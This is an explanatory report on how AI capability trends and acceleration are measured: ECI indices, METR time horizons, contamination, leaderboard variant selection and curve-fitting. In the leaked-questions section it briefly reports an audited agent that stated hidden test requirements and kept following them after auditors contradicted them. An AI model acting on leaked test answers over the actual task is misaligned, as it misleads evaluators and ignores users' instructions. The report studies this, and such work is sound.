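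Differences in token use don't explain the gap. Newer models tend to use more tokens on each task, so the price per token should fall faster than the price of a finished task, yet Zhu's price per token falls more slowly. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per task, but the token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and the results are compatible with either a rise or a fall. Epoch AI, which tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, estimates that the price falls 13-fold a year.

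The difference that matters most for the argument about intervals is in how Zhu holds capability constant. Few models have exactly the same capability, so the method estimates how much buyers pay for an extra unit of it and subtracts that from the change in price:

$$\text{change in index} = \text{change in average log price} - \beta \times \text{change in average capability}$$

Here $\beta$ is the extra log price per unit of capability. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but their greater capability was worth 0.58 a year, so the price adjusted for capability fell by 0.51 a year. All of that fall comes from the capability term, so it depends on the distances between models on the capability scale.

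Zhu tested how much those distances matter by removing six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have trained on the answers. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But in the version of the index that takes each capability estimate at face value, the yearly fall shrank by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.38. The main estimate shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, a change that could be due to chance.

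A threshold avoids that problem, but it can't show how prices have changed at levels no model has reached before, since those levels have no earlier price. Although the price of reaching a fixed level has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If the price of a fixed amount of computation falls tenfold while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

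## Which releases count as the series

The same index can show quite different trends depending on which models are included. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta's best ECI score rose 4 points, from 129.0 (Llama 3.1-405B) to 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick). Over the same months, the best score from any developer rose nearly 15 points, from 130.0 to 144.6.

The table compares five series over about two years, using ECI values that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. The rates use only the first and last entries, so they are rough.

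| Series | Start | End | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model from any developer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 130.0 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 | 16.5 |
| Meta's best model | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024: 129.0 | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026: 155.2 | 12.9 |
| Google's Gemma models with about 30 billion weights | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024: 122.4 | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026: 142.4 | 11.3 |
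| Best open-weight model | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024: 129.0 | Kimi K3, July 2026: 157.3 | 14.3 |
| Average of all models released that month | June 2024 (5 models): 121.1 | June 2026 (7 models): 151.4 | 15.2 |

The records from all developers show what the best available model could do on a given date. They are useful to a regulator who wants to know when something first became possible, but they show little about any one company.

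A single developer's series shows that company's progress, including its failures and changes of plan. Meta gained 4 points in the nine months before Llama 4 Maverick and almost 20 in the following year, when it replaced Llama with Muse Spark.

A series of models of one size shows how much capability fits on given hardware. Its gains have to come from better data and methods or longer training, because the network doesn't grow. A series of models in one price tier shows how much capability a fixed budget buys. The open-weight series shows how much capability is available to everyone, including people who would misuse it, because anyone can download and modify the models.

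Including every release describes the typical model, but the average depends on what companies happen to publish. In September 2024, OpenAI set a new record with o1-mini, yet the month's average was 119.6, below the June figure. Alibaba released six small coding models that month, and without them the average would have been 131.7.

### Four ways of preparing the data

After choosing the models, an analyst still has to decide what counts as a data point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four rules, and its broad conclusions hold under all of them:

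- **Records only** keeps a model if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release.
- **Named releases** keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drops minor variants.
- **Best model each day** gives every calendar day the highest score that any model has reached so far.
- **Interpolated daily best** joins successive records with straight lines and takes a value for each day from those lines.

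A hypothetical developer has models that improve at a steady 10 points a year. It releases Model 1 in month 0 with a score of 100, Model 2 in month 12 with 110, and Model 3 in month 24 with 120. After that, it releases an update every three months, each 2.5 points better than the last, and every fourth update gets a new number. It also releases a cheap Model 2 Mini in month 18, which scores 108.

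The records rule drops the Mini, and the named-releases rule drops both the Mini and the small updates. Under either rule, the remaining points lie on a straight line with a slope of 10 points a year. The daily rules give these yearly averages:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model each day | 100 | 110 | 123.75 | 133.75 |
| Interpolated daily best | 105 | 115 | 125 | 135 |

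The daily best score rises by 10 points, then 13.75, then 10. Progress seems to speed up by 38% in the third year and then slow down, although only the release schedule changed. With yearly releases, the newest model is six months old on average, so the daily best score trails the developer's progress by 5 points, compared with 1.25 points with quarterly releases. This 3.75-point difference looks like extra progress in the year the schedule changed.

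Interpolation removes this effect, but it assigns a score of 105 to a day in month 6 when nobody could use a model better than 100. It also can't fill in the days after the latest record, because the next record is unknown. The daily best is therefore a better measure of what people could use, though interpolation tracks the speed of development more closely.

The records rule has a different weakness. Eight of the eleven records in the example come from the last two years, so an ordinary line fit depends mostly on that period. This is harmless when progress is steady, but it would matter if those two years were unusual.

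### How a record line can rise without progress

A record line can't fall, even when a newer release scores lower. OpenAI's first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 126.2, and the June version has 121.9. The record stayed at 126.2 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5. The 90% intervals of the two GPT-4 versions overlap, so the June version may not have been worse. The March score may have been high by chance, which would partly explain why the record stayed flat for almost a year.

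Luck can raise a record line too. Suppose that all models have the same true level $\mu$ and that their scores differ only through normally distributed measurement noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected record after $n$ models is

$$E[\text{record}_n] = \mu + e_n\sigma, \qquad e_{10} \approx 1.54, \quad e_{50} \approx 2.25$$

With $\sigma = 2$ ECI points, the expected record is 3.1 points above the true level after 10 models and 4.5 points after 50. The line rises by 1.4 points between the tenth and fiftieth models even though all the models are equally good. Two points is a plausible size for the noise, since Claude Opus 5's 90% interval runs from 158.9 to 164.7. But some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and wouldn't create false records.

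The rise of more than 32 points in two years is far too large for noise to explain. When progress and the rate of releases are both steady, noise raises the whole record line by a roughly constant amount without changing its slope. A change in the release rate distorts the slope, even with interpolation, because more releases mean more chances of a lucky score.

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses resampling to correct the scores at every position on a leaderboard. A simpler remedy is to retest the winner on new questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies software that repeatedly generates candidate improvements and keeps the one with the best score. The software's estimates of its gains were too high. Scoring the first and last versions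 on 64 unused items removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, and it used a tenth of the resources of the original scoring. An evaluator could retest the first and last record holders in a series this way.

### Training aimed at the test

Noise affects old and new models alike, but developers may also have prepared the newer models better for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines preparation that stops short of cheating, such as adding question-and-answer examples to the pre-training data without including any of the test's own questions.

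They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $c_e$ is the point below which models only guess, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

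Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same relevant material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both benchmarks. When only a set of older models received this training, they scored 8.6 and 22.3 points higher than the same models without it, similar to the original gap between old and new models.

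Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant advantage when the score depended on which answer a model rated most probable. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models had an advantage of 11 to 12 points. They were better at multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

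The adjustment cut measured progress since November 2023 to about a sixth on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. These figures hold training compute constant, which leaves out gains from larger training runs, and they come from base models with at most 70 billion weights, so they don't show that the best models had stopped improving. But a reduction this large makes a rising MMLU score poor evidence of growing knowledge unless the models have had similar preparation.

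The adjustment is hard to apply to today's leading models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that it takes substantial fine-tuning and that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable. Outsiders also can't freely retrain a closed model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a check that requires no retraining. It tests whether scores on one benchmark shifted relative to scores on another after the first benchmark was released.

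### Leaked questions

Training data sometimes contains test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits of a software agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had not been given. Its predecessor never did. The newer agent kept following the requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. The paper also reports tests of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. Shown a few examples and left to continue, some models wrote out other test questions in full, with the options and answers.

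The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right, including ten leaked ones, its score falls to 70%. This is a cautious figure, since the model might have solved some of those anyway. Leaving out the ten leaked items would give 70 of 90, or 78%.

Leaks may distort comparisons between current models less than they distort trends over time. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that if all models have memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, their scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. But a model that finished training before a test existed can't have seen its questions, while every later model might have, so scores can rise more steeply over time than capability does.

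Some public tests show no sign of a leak. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared models' scores on Vietnam's 2025 national exams, which had been public for over a year, with their scores on the June 2026 exams. After adjusting for human candidates' results in each year, it found no statistically significant drop on the newer exams across ten subjects. The paper describes this as a null result, not as proof that the models hadn't seen the older exams.

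### Choosing which variant to submit

Developers can also raise a score by trying many variants of a model and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4.

In a test of the effect, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing many variants raised the best score by 50 points or more.

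LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and that the identical copies' ratings agreed within their margins of error. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect vanishes as new votes arrive. The best of 50 equal variants is expected to score 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The identical copies had margins of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these are 95% intervals. The effect of luck was probably larger in the experiment with identical copies than in LMArena's example, but well below the simulated figures.

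New votes correct for luck, but they don't show how many variants a developer tried. If a company tested one variant of an old model and 27 of its successor, the successor had more chances to suit the voters' tastes. Willison objected that the operators' first replies ignored this cherry-picking. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

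The tested variant may not be the one people can download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference. They then added the downloadable version. An entry called "Llama 4 Maverick" in a series could therefore refer to either version.

### More computation per answer

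OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models that use more computation on each answer. These versions set 5 of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. Two series that begin with GPT-5 in August 2025 show the effect.

| End of the series, April 2026 | ECI | Gain since GPT-5 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 11.7 | 16.5 |

Ending with the Pro version makes progress look 35% faster. That is fair for showing the best result money can buy, but a comparison of the models themselves should use the same budget at both ends, or at least report how it changed. WeirdML V2 comes closer to an equal budget because it gives every model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI found steady progress on WeirdML V2 while progress on three other measures sped up, but the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning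 models.

### Release dates and withheld models

A model could enter a series when its training ends, when the company starts using it internally, when selected customers get access, or when anyone can use it. The end of training is the best date for measuring how fast developers improve their models, but companies seldom publish it. The date of internal use matters if a model speeds up the company's own research. Most series use the public release date, which outsiders can check and which suits questions about what people could use.

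If two models finish training a time $\Delta t$ apart and reach the public after delays $d_1$ and $d_2$, the rate measured by release dates is

$$\frac{C_2 - C_1}{\Delta t + d_2 - d_1}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are their levels. A constant delay makes no difference. But suppose the models finish a year apart with a gain of 14 points, and safety testing lengthens the delay from one month to four. The releases are then 15 months apart, and the rate falls to 11.2 points a year.

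Even the public release date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI dates xAI's Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, but Singh and colleagues record it at the top of Chatbot Arena on 4 March. Its successor, Grok 4, came out on 9 July and scored 7.8 points higher on the ECI. The rate of improvement is therefore 31 points a year using the April date, or 22 using the March date.

A series can also miss models that developers don't release to the public. Epoch AI's data has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic published a system card for it. Arena lists only publicly available models. If it lists a model early, it removes the model if the developer doesn't release it within two weeks.

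The capability of the best public model is a lower bound on that of the best model in existence. If developers began withholding their strongest models, the public trend line would flatten while their work continued, then jump when they released one. Including withheld models in the series would fill the gap, but outsiders would often have to rely on the results developers chose to disclose.

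## Estimating the rate and detecting acceleration

After choosing a scale and a series, an analyst estimates a rate from the dated scores. On the ECI, the usual method is to fit a straight line to the scores and take its slope in points a year. For time horizons, analysts fit the line to the logarithm of the horizon, because horizons have grown exponentially. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fits the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. The slope of that line gives the number of doublings a year, but analysts usually report its inverse, the time one doubling takes.

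### Doubling times from a few models

If the horizon grows from $h_1$ to $h_2$ in $\Delta t$ days, the doubling time is

$$\frac{\Delta t}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a table that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 986 days later. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times in between:

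$$\frac{986}{\log_2(320/3.5)} \approx 151\ \text{days}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Starting from there gives

$$\frac{273}{\log_2(320/60)} \approx 113\ \text{days}$$

Most of the difference between 151 and 113 days comes from one flat stretch in 2023, so it is weak evidence that growth sped up in 2025. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, hardly better than the March version, and starting from the November version gives 116 days.

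The horizons are also uncertain. METR's 95% intervals run from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Combining the low end for Opus 4.5 with the high end for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of 401 days, and the opposite ends give 61 days. The same calculation for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 gives 213 and 112 days, a much narrower range because the errors are spread over more doublings. Both ranges are too wide, since the models took the same tests and some errors shift both models' horizons in the same direction. Still, in a January post from METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

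Using more models helps. The table shows the record holders of 2025 among the models in METR's table.

| Model | Release | Horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | 50 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | 137 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | 188 days |

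These models seem to show a sharp slowdown if we compare each one only with the one before it. A least-squares line through all four gives a doubling time of 120 days. Errors in the individual horizons distort the estimated rate more when the steps are short, and fitting a line averages out some of that error.

### METR's fitted values

METR fits such lines to all the record-setting models it has tested. In March 2025, it first estimated a doubling about every seven months since 2019. For the January 2026 version, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

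| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Acceleration is an increase in the slope of a trend, on a stated scale and over stated periods. A convenient measure is the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier slope. With doubling times, the ratio is the earlier time divided by the later one, because a shorter doubling time means a steeper slope. METR's figures give 196/89 ≈ 2.2, but that isn't quite a slope ratio, because the period since 2019 includes the period since 2024. A clean comparison would end the earlier period where the later one begins.

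Switching to the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year. The trend steepened because the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It retested only 14 of its 33 models, and the 196-day figure for the new tasks relies on old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

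In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake in its fitting. The program had penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty made each model's success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer, so the strongest models' curves crossed 50% at task lengths that were too long. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. Opus 4.5's horizon is now 293 minutes. If the other horizons stayed the same, this would lengthen the two doubling times worked out above from 151 to 154 days and from 113 to 119. Even a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or about a month's progress at the 89-day rate.

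Other choices affect the estimated rate more. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and when it left out the public ones, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. That would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 from about 138 days to about 153. Most of the alternatives METR tried also lowered the newest models' horizons, which would make the trend somewhat less steep.

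Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the recorded times. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the trend, but one that grows with task length would. For example, if METR's more skilled testers tended to attempt the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

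By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. As the previous revision showed, any comparison between the new figures and those of January 2026 has to allow for the change of tasks.

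### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A steeper slope in recent years could come from choosing a convenient starting date. In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to avoid this by asking which of several curves best predicted results that it hadn't used to fit them. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with an added GPT-3.5 score that extends the series back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
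- a mathematics index that combines FrontierMath with competition problems and other tests
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems

It fitted eight curves to each. Here $y$ is the measure and $t$ is the time in years since the first model.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a possible change of slope |
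| Piecewise linear | A single line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | A possible change of slope at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | A slope that rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Growth in proportion to the level above $a$ |
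| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | An infinite value at a finite date |

These forms apply to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line represents exponential growth in the horizon itself, and an exponential curve represents much faster growth.

To test the curves as forecasts, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early models only (up to June 2024 for the ECI), measured its error on results from the following six months, added one more observation, and repeated the procedure until the data ran out. A flexible curve can match past scores closely by fitting noise, but it then tends to predict later scores badly. Epoch AI also left out observations in turn to see whether a different curve would have performed best. It describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal statistical test.

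Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, the reasoning split predicted best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

The test gives better evidence that progress accelerated than of the form the acceleration took. Several other accelerating curves predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. Nobody could have split reasoning models from other models in June 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, and testing on later data doesn't correct for choosing a curve's shape in hindsight. The "reasoning" label is also imprecise, because developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning over the same few months, and the data can't separate the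 effects of these changes from those of reasoning itself.

All three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, and a program can check the answers, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where success is harder to verify. WeirdML V2 also tests programming, but recent training hasn't focused on working within its tight limits on attempts and tools, and it may have too little data from before reasoning models to reveal a modest acceleration.

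Evidence from ordinary work would help show how general the acceleration is. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data contradict the extrapolations. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and the work people choose to give a model is a different sample from a fixed test. Even so, METR's trend may not hold for less neatly specified work.

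### A jump or a steeper line

A new method can raise capability once, after which progress continues at the old rate, or it can make each later year more productive. Let $D$ be 0 before a date $t_0$ and 1 afterwards. Then

$$y = a + bt + JD + d(t - t_0)D$$

where $J$ is the size of the jump and $d$ is the change of slope. The slope ratio is $(b + d)/b$, whatever the size of $J$.

A one-time jump can look like a change of slope. Suppose that capability rises by 6 points a year, with an extra 5 points in the middle of a two-year period. A single line through five half-yearly scores has a slope of 9 points a year, although the underlying rate never changed. A line through only later scores would have a slope of 6. The distinction matters for forecasts because, four years on, the jump still adds only 5 points, whereas a lasting increase of 8 points a year would add 32.

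The ECI data show signs of both a jump and a steeper slope. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the slope at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for other models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, least-squares lines through the same scores give 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for the others. The jump was about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

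A single jump without a steeper slope would have brought the best score to only about 148 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The gains were also steady, at about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Fable 5. Extending this trend to September 2026 gives a score of about 165, and Epoch AI has since scored GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at 166. On this scale, the steeper slope has lasted for two years. However, a rapid series of small jumps would look the same, and could stop if developers ran out of new methods.

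The older slope is less certain because it depends heavily on GPT-4's score from March 2023, which may have been high by chance. If the model's true level was the 121.9 of the June version, the slope for non-reasoning models rises from about 6 points a year to about 8, and the slope ratio drops from 2.3 to about 1.7. The non-reasoning records from February 2024 to February 2025 rise at almost 11 points a year, which would make the ratio only 1.3. Starting just after a flat year biases that slope upward, but the rise still suggests that progress was already speeding up before reasoning models arrived, or that the same changes in training also helped models not labeled as reasoning models.

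### The 2024 bend as an artefact

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis offers a different explanation for the acceleration. Both the ECI and METR's scale join easier tests to harder ones, and the 2024 bend in the trend appears at about the point where the leading models moved from the easier tests to the harder ones. If scores rise more on the harder tests for a given improvement, steady progress could look like acceleration.

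METR's set contains 66 very short software tasks, called SWAA, and 157 mostly longer ones, called HCAST. The leading models' scores start to climb faster at about 25%, close to the point where they have finished most of the short tasks. Lewis expects long tasks to separate models more sharply because a long task is a chain of short ones. For a chain of 20 steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing the whole chain from 36% to 82%.

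This would also explain an odd result from METR. When METR edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A single curve fitted to all the tasks has a slope between the gradual one of the short tasks and the steeper one of the long tasks. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

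Lewis compared the slopes of the ECI's benchmarks and found that those from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without regularisation. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The ECI may therefore have shifted towards measuring those skills just as models got better at them. WeirdML, where progress didn't speed up, is a single benchmark with a comparatively gentle slope. The mathematics index combines one older, gentler benchmark with newer, steeper ones, and its trend seems to Lewis to bend less than the ECI's.

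Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The explanation predicts steeper benchmarks, but they could also appear if the acceleration were real and the ECI had measured it correctly. The older benchmarks may look gentle only because most of their results come from recent models, which score close to the maximum. Lewis also chose 2024 as the dividing line somewhat arbitrarily, had to look up some release dates, and admits to perhaps seeing a pattern in the mathematics index because it would fit the explanation.

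Steeper benchmarks don't by themselves make the ECI rise faster, because its formula gives each benchmark its own slope. If capability rises by one unit on a benchmark with a slope of 2, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 2, and dividing by the slope recovers the one unit. But if the slope were wrongly estimated at 1.5, the same results would look like a gain of 1.33 units. Lewis's two steepness figures give a rough idea of how large this error could be. If new benchmarks are really twice as steep as old ones and the published index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it exaggerates recent gains by a third. Correcting for this would lower the trend's slope ratio from 2.3 to about 1.7, so the error could explain part of the acceleration but not all of it. Any effect from the scale shifting towards reasoning is harder to estimate.

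METR reports that leaving out the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, which is too little to explain the doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Combining the SWAA tasks with longer ones could still distort the comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were too weak for most of the longer tasks.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for models than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' time horizons moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet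 (60 minutes), a period that includes all of 2024.

If ability had grown steadily, the doubling time should have lengthened once the models were past it. Instead, it was about 117 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 113 days from there to Opus 4.5. Fithian's curve therefore makes the growth of 2024 less impressive and the growth of 2025 more impressive. It may move the acceleration to a later date without removing it.

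WeirdML can't settle the dispute because both accounts predict its result, Lewis's because the benchmark has a gentle slope and Epoch AI's because recent training hasn't focused on its conditions. A better test would use a benchmark that has a gentle slope and answers a program can check, and that allows tools and many attempts. Epoch AI's account predicts a bend in 2024 on such a benchmark, and Lewis's doesn't. The benchmark would have to cover models from before and after that year, which means running old models again where developers still offer them. Refitting the ECI with only older or only newer benchmarks would take less work, but Lewis didn't try it because with so little data, noise might hide a real bend. METR could also estimate a separate steepness for each task instead of one for each model, a change it considers reasonable but hadn't made by March 2026.

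### Anthropic since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the slope ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for more kinds of error.

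An estimate of acceleration based only on public models can jump with a single release. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it rose by 16.4 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier rate. Claude Fable 5 came out twelve days later and scored almost 5 points higher, which raises the ratio to 1.7.

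In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out, because they continue the faster trend. However, including them could make the trend look steeper than it is if they are dated from when Anthropic started using them, while older models are dated from their public release.

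Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders can't check which dates or scores matter most. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it calls that figure very uncertain. It also warns that its index covers work that is easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would raise the slope ratio even if the current pace were normal.

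## What one release says about the trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many people had hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and when they didn't see it, some concluded that AI progress was stalling.

Coverage of GPT-5's launch was divided. TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) described a sense that progress "may no longer be exponential", and CTech's *AI plateau?* reported that researchers doubted whether further scaling could bring meaningful gains. Five days after the launch, Futurism called the model "a bit of a dud" and quoted Axios's verdict that it had "landed with a thud". But Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) quoted Simon Willison, who called GPT-5 his new favourite model.

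To get from "this model is disappointing" to "progress has stalled", one needs four premises:

1. People's impression of the model reflects its level.
2. The model is the best its developer could make.
3. People are comparing it with the right predecessor.
4. One release can outweigh the releases before it.

### Impressions and measurements

In ChatGPT, a router sent some GPT-5 users' questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes the anger this caused. Published test results often come from the reasoning model at its highest setting, and someone who mostly used the fast model learned little about what the reasoning model could do. There is no separate ECI score for GPT-5's fast model, but the gap between variants can be large. Epoch AI gives a later model, GPT-5.5, an ECI score of 158.7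 and GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 143.6, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier.

Some users wanted an older model back, and OpenAI restored access to it, according to The Week's *GPT-5*. They may have preferred its manner, but such a preference isn't evidence about capability.

Impressions can also be too favourable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster.

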